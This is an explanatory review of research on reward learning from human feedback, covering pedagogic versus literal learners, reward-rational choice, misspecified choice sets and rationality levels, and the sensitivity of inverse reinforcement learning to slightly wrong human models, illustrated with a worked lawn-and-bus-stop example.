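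Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, had 48 people teach patterns to a literal learner and a pedagogic one. Participants saw a target pattern of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles and placed symbols on an empty grid, one at a time, until the learner guessed which of 17,976 patterns they meant. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogic learner, and 77% of them found it easier to work with. They taught it about as efficiently as a simulated teacher that followed the teaching formula. Some reported that it could infer a pattern's size from just the corners, whereas they had to show the literal learner where the pattern stopped.

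Participants saw a new guess after every symbol, so they could find out what worked, and they became more efficient as the experiment went on. In the coloured-tile experiment, no learner responded to each step. Feedback after each step lets people adapt to a learner whose model of them is slightly wrong, which may partly explain the contrast with Milli and Dragan's result.

Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, asked 30 people to communicate regular expressions, which are rules for matching text, such as "any number of 1s followed by a single 0". Half of the participants could give only strings that matched the rule. They succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pedagogic learner and 29 of 60 with the literal one. The other half could also give strings that did not match, and they succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts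 with the pedagogic learner and 58 of 60 with the literal one. The literal learner still took more work from participants, who needed a median of 5 examples with it and 2 with the pedagogic learner. They also found non-matching strings mentally demanding to think of.

The literal learner in these experiments was a rather weak baseline, since it chose at random among all the programs that fitted the examples. Pu, Ellis and colleagues also tried a learner with a handwritten preference for simpler patterns. With a simulated teacher, it needed 3.8 symbols on average, not many more than the pedagogic learner's 3.3, so a sensible prior can apparently provide much of the benefit of a teaching model.

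*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a person gives a single example, and each program either fits it or doesn't, the pedagogic learner ranks the fitting programs in an order that doesn't depend on the example. In that case, the learner could replace its reasoning about the teacher with one fixed list of programs, from most to least preferred. With several examples, a fixed list is only an approximation. In a small live study, eight people communicated regular expressions to a learner that used such a list. They succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 66% for the literal learner.

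The same paper comes closest to repeating Milli and Dragan's comparison of matched and mismatched pairs. It replays the examples that people gave in the two earlier experiments to both kinds of learner, whichever one they were originally talking to:

| Task and original learner | Literal learner succeeds | Pedagogic learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, literal | 64% | 75% |
| Patterns, pedagogic | 15% | 92% |
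| Regular expressions, literal | 28% | 88% |
| Regular expressions, pedagogic | 13% | 82% |

The pedagogic learner does better than the literal one in every row. The rows for people who originally had a pedagogic learner exaggerate its advantage, because those people stopped giving examples as soon as that learner had learned correctly, which was often too early for a literal learner. But the pedagogic learner also does better with examples that people chose for a literal learner.

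This does not contradict the theorem, because nobody in these experiments was a literal person. Someone may cross a lawn just to get to the bus, but the only reason to give a machine an example is to tell it something. The replays therefore correspond to the top row of the lawn table, where the pedagogic learner should do better. They do count against extending Milli and Dragan's result with the Show group to everyone who tries to teach, but they cannot show what happens when a machine mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson.

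### Inferring what the teacher has in mind

A designer doesn't have to settle in advance how people teach. In *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) criticise the usual practice of assigning every person a single strategy, because the same action can mean several different things. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested an alternative using language, in direct response to Milli and Dragan's warning.

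Their participants played guides who help tourists pick mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". Each tourist had one patch of mushrooms in view and would then visit zero, one or three more that the guide couldn't see. The horizon is the total number of patches a tourist visits. An instruction is ideal for a tourist who will visit no more patches, while a description is more useful to one who will visit several more. The 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice and mostly chose the type that suited the tourist's horizon.

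The learner has to work out how much each feature of a mushroom is worth, and the right answer depends on the guide's horizon. If the learner assumes too long a horizon, it will treat advice about one patch as a general lesson. In a simulation, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that a learner that made this mistake did worse than a literal one, as Milli and Dragan would expect.

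Sumers and colleagues' solution is to infer the horizon, h, together with the rewards:

P(reward | advice) ∝ Σ P(advice | reward, h) · P(h) · P(reward)

The sum runs over the possible horizons. Advice given as an instruction suggests a short horizon, while advice given as a description suggests a long one.

They scored each learner by the average reward it would earn in a new patch after one piece of advice:

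| Learner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pedagogic, with one fixed horizon for everyone | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon |
| Pedagogic, told the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Pedagogic, infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Even the learners with a fixed horizon did better than the literal learner, although their assumption was wrong for many tourists. The learner that inferred the horizon did slightly but significantly better than the one that knew it. People didn't follow the theory exactly, so a guide might give advice that suited only the first patch even when the tourist had several to visit, and a learner that inferred the horizon could allow for that. But when the learners went on to gather mushrooms by trial and error, the one that knew the horizon did slightly better.

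People also departed from the model in a way that no learner allowed for. The model predicts that guides will exaggerate if this leads tourists to better mushrooms, for instance by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true statement instead, even though it earned the tourists less. A learner that assumed honesty could have drawn stronger conclusions from their statements.

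Most of the gain over the literal learner came from instructions. This literal learner followed an instruction if the named mushroom was there and chose at random if it wasn't, without inferring anything about the guide's preferences. Milli and Dragan's literal learner does infer a reward from what it observes, so it would have been a stronger baseline. Because the experimenters asked for the most helpful advice, these participants were all teaching too.

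The same method would work on the lawn, with "teaching or not" in place of the horizon. If a learner assumes that half of all people teach, it predicts that someone will take the pavement on 3/8 of walks when the grass is allowed, halfway between 1/4 and 1/2. After a walk on the pavement, it puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 3/11, or 0.27. If half of people actually teach, this learner scores −0.403 on average, compared with −0.409 for the literal learner and −0.413 for the pedagogic one.

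The improvement is small because a single walk is weak evidence of whether the person is teaching. Watching for longer could give much stronger evidence, since somebody who steps back and forth across the edge of the lawn is probably not walking to a bus.

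## From 2020: one formula for every kind of feedback

Most of the methods described so far learn from one kind of behaviour, usually a demonstration. In 2020 Jeon and colleagues proposed reward-rational choice, in which a learner treats demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and presses of a stop button all as noisily rational choices.

For each kind of feedback, the learner needs a choice set, which contains the options the person was choosing among, and a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability that the person picks option c is then

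P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over the choice set, and r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for. This is the exponential formula from 2007 with the grounding function ψ added. A push or a button press has no reward of its own, so ψ maps it to a behaviour that does.

### Four kinds of feedback on the lawn

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from the corner of the lawn to the bus stop. As before, the learner starts from even odds that the grass is allowed, and β = 1.

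| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for | P(allowed) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks along the pavement | Every route they could walk | That route | 0.36 |
| Picks the pavement over the grass on a map | The two routes on the map | That route | 0.36 |
| Pushes the robot onto the pavement | Every possible push, or none | The robot's route, bent by the push | 0.30 |
| Presses stop as the robot reaches the grass | Stop, or do nothing | Standing still, or carrying on | 0.12 |

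The demonstration and the comparison give the same result only because the lawn has just two routes. If there were also a muddy track, a demonstration would be a choice among three routes, while a comparison would still be between two.

In the correction example, the robot is about to cut across the edge of the lawn. The person can push it onto the pavement, push it further onto the grass or leave it alone. The last two options both end with the robot on the grass. If the grass is allowed, the three options are equally good, so the person chooses each with a probability of 1/3. If the grass is off limits, the person pushes the robot onto the pavement with a probability of 0.79. With a real robot arm, a push moves only one point of the planned path. The grounding function then computes a smooth path close to the original that passes through the new point and keeps the same start and end.

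Pressing stop leaves the robot at the corner, which is worth 0 points, while carrying on is worth 9 or 7. A press is very unlikely under either rule, because nobody should give up the bus stop to avoid a 2-point penalty. Its probability is about 1 in 8,100 if the grass is allowed and 1 in 1,100 if it is not. A learner that sees a press should therefore consider rewards it had almost dismissed. If it had given a 20-point penalty a probability of 1 in 1,000, perhaps because somebody had just sown the lawn, the press would raise that probability to 66%.

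Jeon and colleagues fit several other signals into the same scheme. An untrodden lawn is evidence that people have chosen to walk around it. Praise and blame are choices too. Studies have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so blame means that the expected behaviour would have been better. An instruction such as "do not go into the water" is a choice among things the person could have said. The robot could obey it by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so.

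If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their likelihoods. Combining feedback is useful because each kind leaves different gaps. *MAVRL* (2026) compares four kinds on a simulated grid. Demonstrations determined the reward along the person's path but left much of the grid uncertain. Stops identified the bad areas but gave little information about the good ones. Ratings located the goal but revealed little about the area around it. Comparisons covered more ground, but they sometimes led the learner to assign a high reward to places that people only passed through. A learner that combined all four reconstructed the reward closely.

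The choice set is often too large to sum over. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that practical versions may rely on a finite set of states, rewards that are weighted sums of features, or random samples of the options.

### Why push it when you could switch it off?

When people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice and model it with the same formula, in which the value of each kind of feedback is the average reward of the behaviour it would lead to.

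Suppose the person beside the lawn can use either their hands or the stop button. If the grass is allowed, both are worth about 9 points, because the robot will reach the bus stop anyway. If it is off limits, using their hands is worth 8.57 on average, since they will probably push the robot onto the pavement. The button is worth only 6.99, because the best it offers is to let the robot cross. With a rationality coefficient of 1 for the choice between hands and button, the person uses their hands half the time in the first case and 83% of the time in the second. After a push, a learner that accounts for this puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.20 instead of 0.30.

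In simulations on a grid with lava, the person could correct the robot or switch it off. A learner that used the meta-choice, meaning the person's choice between these two kinds of feedback, ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored it. The advantage grew as people chose more carefully. When they chose at random, assuming a sensible choice considerably harmed learning. As with teaching, the extra inference is safe only if people behave as the learner assumes.

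### Options the person did not have

The learner knows what the options were when someone compares two routes on a map, but has to guess them when someone gives a demonstration. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

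Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the person had the best of all the options that either side considered, and by whether the learner's list was too short, too long, or both missing some of the person's options and including extra ones. They tested each class of error on four simulated grids with lava, where a person chose the best route on their own list and the learner interpreted that choice using a different list. Regret here is how much less true reward the learner gets than one with the right list, so it can be negative.

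| Did the person have the best option? | Learner's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Mixture | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Mixture | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The last class did by far the most harm, with a maximum regret of 24.7, because it is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one case, the person chose the slightly better of two long routes through lava. The learner's list contained only that route and better ones, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

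The same thing can happen on the lawn if a hedge hides the pavement and the person knows only of the forbidden grass and a muddy track that loses them 5 points. They take the grass. A learner with the correct list of options would put the probability that the grass is allowed at 0.51, because almost anyone would prefer the grass to the mud. A learner that wrongly assumes the person rejected the pavement would put it at 0.81.

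An innocent assumption about which routes to consider can also cause regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal", while the learner also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The resulting regret was 0.666.

The first two rows of the table mirror each other because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain when the person would choose the same option from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero if each pair of lists is as likely one way round as the other. The losses and gains don't cancel this way if the designer's lists are always too long or always too short.

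Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, since this makes the worst class of error less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, somebody steering a robot arm with a joystick tries to keep a cup of coffee upright, but can do no better than spill three quarters of it. A robot that assumes they could have spilled none will conclude that they wanted to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot with too long a list can become certain of the wrong reward, while one with too short a list will at worst learn nothing.

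The two papers agree more than their advice suggests. In Freedman and colleagues' results, the average harm was close to zero when the person had the best option and clearly positive when they did not. The −0.04 that favours long lists is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases. Both sets of results therefore point to the danger of crediting people with good options they never had. Adding bad options does not always fix this. If the learner beside the hedge adds the muddy track to its list but keeps the pavement, its answer is still 0.81.

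Jonnavittula and Losey's method builds the list from what the person did, adding only similar or simpler alternatives, such as the same movement with some jitter. The person's attempt spills less coffee than these alternatives, so the robot infers that they wanted the cup upright. Waiting for the person to reveal their own list would take too long. For example, if someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance of seeing them turn it over even once in 50 attempts is at most 29%.

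### Measuring how rational someone is

The formula also needs a value of β, which researchers have often just set to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked whether β is worth measuring. Choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so their method begins with a calibration phase in which the person pursues a reward the learner already knows. The learner then picks the β that makes the person's choices most probable. If someone who knows that the grass carries a 2-point penalty keeps to the pavement on 88 walks out of 100, the best fit is log(88/12) / 2, or about 1.

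They tested this on simulated people in grids of 100 coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. The learner fitted β using five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then used five more to infer an unknown reward. For demonstrations, comparisons and stops, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true value. It worked much better than a default of 1 when people were noisier than a β of 1 implies. The default did little harm when people were more rational than that.

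The same asymmetry appears in the lawn example. Suppose the person's true β is 1 and walking on the grass is allowed half the time. With the same logarithmic score, a learner that ignores the person's walk gets −0.693.

| β the learner assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.660 |
| 0.5 | −0.625 |
| 1 | −0.604 |
| 2 | −0.662 |
| 5 | −1.008 |

A learner that assumes a fifth of the true β still gains something from the walk, but one that assumes five times the true β would do better to ignore the walk. This is because, as Ghosal and colleagues prove, a choice d points worse than the best option has a probability of at most exp(−βd) under the true reward. When the person steps onto the forbidden grass by mistake, this limit is 0.14 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 5, so a learner that assumes too high a β nearly rules out the true reward.

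### An error in the case for guessing low

Ghosal and colleagues also claim that guessing low is safe with perfectly rational people. Their first proposition is that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward fits the choice at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. The proof considers only the numerator of the formula, exp(β · r(c)). The denominator depends on the reward too, and the paper includes it in its next proof. With the denominator restored, the probability of the person's choice is

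P(c | r) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β · gap))

The sum is over the other options, and each gap is how much better the chosen option is than that one. The probability rises as the gaps grow, so at any positive, finite β a reward that exaggerates them fits better than the true one. With β = 1, a walk on the pavement has a probability of 0.88 under a 2-point penalty and 0.993 under a 5-point penalty.

The paper's experiments limit this by giving every candidate reward the same overall size (the squares of its colour values add up to 1), but the proposition still fails. Suppose someone values red squares at 0.8 and blue ones at 0.6, and picks red. Values of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue have the same overall size, but they fit the choice better because the gap between red and blue is 1.41 instead of 0.2.

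The claim is partly true. As β grows without limit, the true reward ties for the best fit, provided the person's choice was the only best one. At β = 0 every reward fits equally well. In between, when a perfect chooser picks one of two options, the true reward always fits better than any reward that ranks them the other way round, because it gives the choice a probability of at least 1/2. The learner can therefore infer correctly which option the person prefers but misjudge how strongly, which matters when it has to make a trade-off. If roadworks make the pavement three steps longer, a learner that infers a 5-point penalty will take the detour, although crossing the grass would earn 7 points and the detour only 6.56.

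The simulations fit this weaker claim. When the default β was too low, regret barely changed, but the error in the reward increased. Ghosal and colleagues say this is because adding a constant to a reward can leave behaviour unchanged, though gaps of the wrong size could also explain it. The case for guessing low rests on the simulations and on the damage that mistakes do at high β, and both still hold.

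### Biased people and real people

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with three of the biases that Chan and colleagues had formalised, and had the learner treat them as merely noisy. Fitting β helped with myopia and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moments. For people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases.

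Fitting β made no difference when the person was optimistic. The best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a β fitted to one was little use for the rest. When the optimism was extreme, no reward function combined with random error came close to the person's behaviour. When the person was very myopic, random error described the behaviour well, but about equally well for every reward function, so a good fit did not help identify the true one.

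The researchers also ran a study in which seven people were shown five reward functions on a screen. They gave five demonstrations for each reward function, then five comparisons for each. The demonstrations were deliberately made hard to give, because the game ran at six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. For each reward function, the learner fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four.

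Fitting β significantly improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The study had 35 trials but only seven people, and trials by the same person are not independent, so the p-values may be too small. The conditions were also ideal for calibration, because participants could read the reward off the screen, and it is hard to make people want what an experimenter has chosen outside a laboratory.

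A single β for each kind of feedback may still be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β vary from one judgement to the next, so the learner gives less weight to answers it predicts will be unreliable.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

A learner that can choose its questions should ask for the feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Jeon and colleagues found in simulations that demonstrations were best while the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues show that this order depends on β. Demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were when people were very noisy, even if they were equally noisy in both kinds of feedback.

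This happens because a demonstration lets the person choose among everything they could do. A very noisy person will often do something irrelevant to what the learner wants to know, such as wandering off down another street. With a comparison, the learner can leave out those options and ask only about grass and pavement, but it has to know what to ask. If it is uncertain about many things, most of its questions will concern something the person is indifferent to, whereas a careful demonstrator will show what matters without being asked.

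A learner that uses the wrong β can therefore ask the wrong questions as well as misread the answers. In one simulation, people were very noisy in demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable in comparisons (β = 10), but the learner assumed β = 1 for both. Most of the harm came from its choice of questions. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, and the learner overestimated everyone's rationality. In that case, misreading the answers did more harm than choosing the wrong questions.

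### Asking before the temptation

Some preferences never show up in one kind of feedback, however much of it the learner collects. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves this for people who face temptation, using a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. A person first chooses a menu, as when a dieter picks a restaurant, and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment value c(x), which is how much the person wants it on reflection, and a temptation value t(x). At the table, they choose the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). Beforehand, they value a menu at

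U(menu) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

Both maximums run over the items on the menu. The second term is the cost of having tempting things within reach.

Suppose that for a dieter, salad has a commitment value of 3 and no temptation value, while cake has a commitment value of 1 and a temptation value of 4. At the table, cake totals 5 and salad 3, so the dieter eats cake. Someone else may simply like cake better, with commitment values of 1 for salad and 3 for cake and a temptation value of 2 for each. The totals are the same, so the two people make the same choice every time. Milli proves that for any record of what a person consumed, another person could have made the same choices with exactly the reverse reflective preferences.

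The two people want different restaurants. For the dieter, a menu with only salad is worth 3, and a menu with both salad and cake is worth 5 − 4 = 1. For the cake lover, the salad menu is worth 1 and the menu with both is worth 3. A learner can tell them apart by asking beforehand, "Would you rather go somewhere that doesn't serve cake?"

Milli turns this into an algorithm. For any two items, comparing the menu that offers both with each single-item menu shows which item the person would choose and which tempts them more. The value of a larger menu depends only on the item they would choose from it and the item that tempts them most. Ten items can form 1,023 menus, but these have at most 55 different values. To rank every menu that can be formed from n items, the learner needs a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to n² log n. An approximate ranking needs only about n log n.

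This theoretical result assumes that people answer without error, are in a reflective mood when the learner asks, and foresee their own temptation. The host with the potato chips could use the method by asking the guest before the party whether to leave the bowl within reach. The method would work for Beth, who avoids the donut shop because she knows what she would do there. But the learner would miss Alice's temptation, because she expects to walk straight past the shop and would see no reason to avoid it.

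## From 2022: how much harm a slightly wrong model does

Every human model leaves something out, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict every action correctly, but small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal would bring it below 99%. It would then look worse than the learner that is wrong about what the person wants.

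Chan and colleagues' simulations had already shown that a badly wrong model can do great harm. From 2022, two groups of theorists studied slightly wrong models and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

### A quirk a hundredth of a millimetre wide

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, consider a learner that picks the reward parameters under which the person's recorded actions are most probable. The parameters are the unknown numbers in the reward function, such as the penalty for walking on the grass. The learner's error is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person and the model, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of

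log(person's probability of the action / model's probability of the action)

This is zero when the two match exactly.

The paper's first theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model and any record of behaviour, one can construct a person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers.

Suppose the person can step onto the grass anywhere along a 10-metre edge. With β = 1, the model predicts that they do so on 12% of walks if the grass is off limits and 50% if it is allowed, with every point along the edge equally likely. The real person follows the model except that, when the grass is off limits, they are 1,000 times as likely as it predicts to step onto the grass within one particular stretch, a hundredth of a millimetre wide. This quirk affects about one walk in 8,000, and the divergence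 is only 0.0007. But if the record consists of a single step in that stretch, the learner assigns a probability of 0.81 to the grass being allowed. A learner that knew about the quirk would assign 0.004.

The theorem places the quirk wherever the record happens to be, and Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice. (They put the squared error at more than half of the largest one possible. The argument supports only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of the range is never further than half the range from the truth.)

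### When a small error stays small

Their second theorem gives a limit on the harm:

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · divergence

The average on the left is over the records the person might produce. The divergence counts only the states the person visits when acting on their true reward. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. So as the parameter grows, an action may become more likely and then less likely, but never the other way round.

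A noisily rational person at the corner of the lawn meets this condition. With β = 1, the bend is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the pavement. If the learner considers penalties of up to 2 points, c is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. Suppose the true penalty is 2 points, but the person strays on 15% of walks instead of the 12% the model predicts. The divergence is 0.0042, so the squared error should be at most 0.080. From a long record of walks, the learner infers a penalty of log(85/15), or 1.73 points, so the squared error is 0.070.

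The limit is much weaker if the learner also considers people who hardly ever slip. With penalties of up to 5 points, c falls to 0.0066, and the same divergence allows an error of more than a point.

Hong and colleagues also describe a case where log-concavity fails. Someone in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid can go up, where they can choose between a prize worth θ and one worth 10 − θ. Suppose another direction leads to a prize worth 6. Going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6. With β = 1 and only these two directions, the person goes up 98% of the time when θ is 0 or 10 and 27% of the time when it is 5. Going up is therefore equally good evidence for a low θ and a high θ, and a tiny error in the model can decide which one the learner infers.

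The published proof of the second theorem contains a slip. It averages one term over the actions of a person with the inferred reward, but the recorded actions come from a person with the true reward. For long records, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The learner picks the parameters that fit best, and strong log-concavity means that the true parameters fit worse by at least c/2 times the squared error. This gap in fit is also at most the divergence, because no model fits people's behaviour better than their own probabilities do. The argument needs log-concavity only in the learner's model, which the designer chooses, so the person's behaviour need not be log-concave.

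### Tests on a grid and a moon lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether small divergences lead to small errors when people have natural biases. In three simulated grids, a person could head for a goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, while others were short-sighted. In both cases, small divergences led to small errors, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

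They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. The players in this second group did not improve during the test, so it did not cover the case Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, in which people's behaviour changes while the learner watches.

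For the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to copy all ten players and treated it as the true person. They then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed this network with a near-perfect player. As the share of the network rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred position fell.

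This is encouraging, but each model contained a larger share of the correct model than the one before, and the last was the correct model itself. A real designer is more likely to correct one bias and leave another in place. Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply their claim that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. Refinement lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error can still rise within that bound. Milli and Dragan's examples show that a model can become less suitable for inference even as its predictions improve.

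In all these tests, the learner also had to infer only one number in the reward. It already knew the rest, including that the lava was worthless and the waypoint was worth exactly 1 point.

### Rewards that count as equivalent

Skalse and Abate allow the reward function to be almost anything. Their first paper on misspecification treats two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same best policies. A stricter version requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order, so that even if a machine never finds the best policy, any improvement on the inferred reward is also an improvement on the true one. A human model is robust to an error if, given unlimited data from people who deviate from the model in that way, the learner is still certain to infer a reward equivalent to the true one.

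The paper proves that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

Another is potential shaping, which moves rewards earlier or later. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. The person receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back, with interest, on leaving. Here are three people at the corner of the lawn who can walk to the bus stop along the pavement or stay where they are, which is worth 0:

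| | Stepping onto the pavement | Reaching the bus stop | Value of the walk if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the bus | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.9 |
| Enjoys the pavement | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Hates setting out, loves arriving | −891 | 1,000 | 9 | −1 |

The second and third rows come from the first by shaping, with Φ(pavement) equal to 10 and −990 respectively. With γ = 0.9, all three people behave identically.

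The third change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. On the icy morning, when one step in ten slips onto the grass, one person might get 0 points for landing on the pavement and lose 2 for slipping, while another loses 1 for the pavement and gains 7 for slipping. Both average −0.2 points per step, so they make the same choices, even though the first person dislikes slipping and the second enjoys it.

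### What each model tolerates

| Human model | People from whom the learner still infers the right best policies | People from whom it still infers the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Those with a different β |
| Causal entropy | Those whose behaviour also fits the model under some reward with the same best policies | Those with a different weight on entropy |

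The first row leaves out people who choose perfectly, because the model is correct for them. The model tolerates no other behavior because it uses only the list of best actions, so any change in that list leads to different best policies.

Assuming noisy rationality does much less harm when the model is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Suppose such a person strays onto forbidden grass on 10% of walks, whatever the penalty. A learner that assumes β = 1 will always infer a penalty of log 9, or about 2.2 points. It correctly learns to keep to the pavement, but not how long a detour is worth taking to avoid the grass. The result does not cover people who usually give in to temptation.

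Ziebart's causal entropy model also assigns extra value to keeping options open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the model may suit travellers who take a slow direct train because they might miss a connection on the faster route. But it can misinterpret the choices of someone who doesn't value keeping options open. If walking on the grass is allowed and there are two routes across it, each as good as the pavement, a person who chooses by Q-values takes the pavement half the time. With β = 1, the model predicts that they will take the pavement less often than that, so the learner wrongly infers that the grass is about 0.6 points worse.

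None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states. The same is true of almost any sensible model, because shaping and redistribution leave behaviour unchanged. The first paper left open whether a small error of this kind would do only a little harm, since its definition treats small and large errors in the reward the same way.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

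To answer that question, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance (short for "standardised reward comparison"). It takes three steps:

1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that shaping and redistribution can produce, and keep the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide this version by its length, the square root of that sum, so that only the relative sizes of the rewards matter.
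3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

Suppose someone chooses every day between pavement, grass and mud, which are worth 0, −2 and −5 points. With a single state, shaping can only add the same number to all three rewards, so the first step amounts to subtracting their average. Here is how some inferred rewards compare with the true ones:

| Inferred rewards (pavement, grass, mud) | Ordinary distance from the truth | STARC distance |
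|---|---|---|
| 0, −20, −50 | 48.5 | 0 |
| 0, −3, −5 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 0, −5, −2 | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| 0, 2, 5 | 10.8 | 1 |

The first row is furthest from the truth by the ordinary measure, but a machine could use it safely because it ranks every policy correctly. The last row reverses the ranking, which always gives a STARC distance of 1. The paper gives a distance of about 0.5 for unrelated rewards, but the formula gives 0.71 for two rewards at right angles. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or to comparing any reward with one that rates all policies equally.

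The main argument for the STARC distance is that it tracks how much harm an inferred reward can do. The worst possible loss from optimising the inferred reward, as a share of the gap between a person's best and worst outcomes, lies between two fixed multiples of the STARC distance. Any other measure with such bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

### A discount factor that is off by a hundredth

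Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5 in every environment except those where actions don't affect what happens next.

In the lawn example, someone wants to catch the bus and has a discount factor of 0.89, so the walk is worth 8.9 to them. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It can explain the behaviour with a reward of 9.89 for reaching the bus stop, which is almost right, or equally well with rewards of −891.1 for setting out and 1,000 for arriving. If it adopts the second explanation and then plans with the correct discount factor, the walk is worth −1.1, so the learner keeps the person at home.

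The same is true of errors about how the world works. If the learner assumes that people slip on one icy step in ten, it can't distinguish the person who dislikes slipping from the one who enjoys it. If the true figure is three in ten, an icy step is worth −0.6 to the first person and 1.4 to the second, so confusing them would matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate's own example is a grid where every step may drift sideways, with two reward functions that are indistinguishable with the drift and exact opposites without it.

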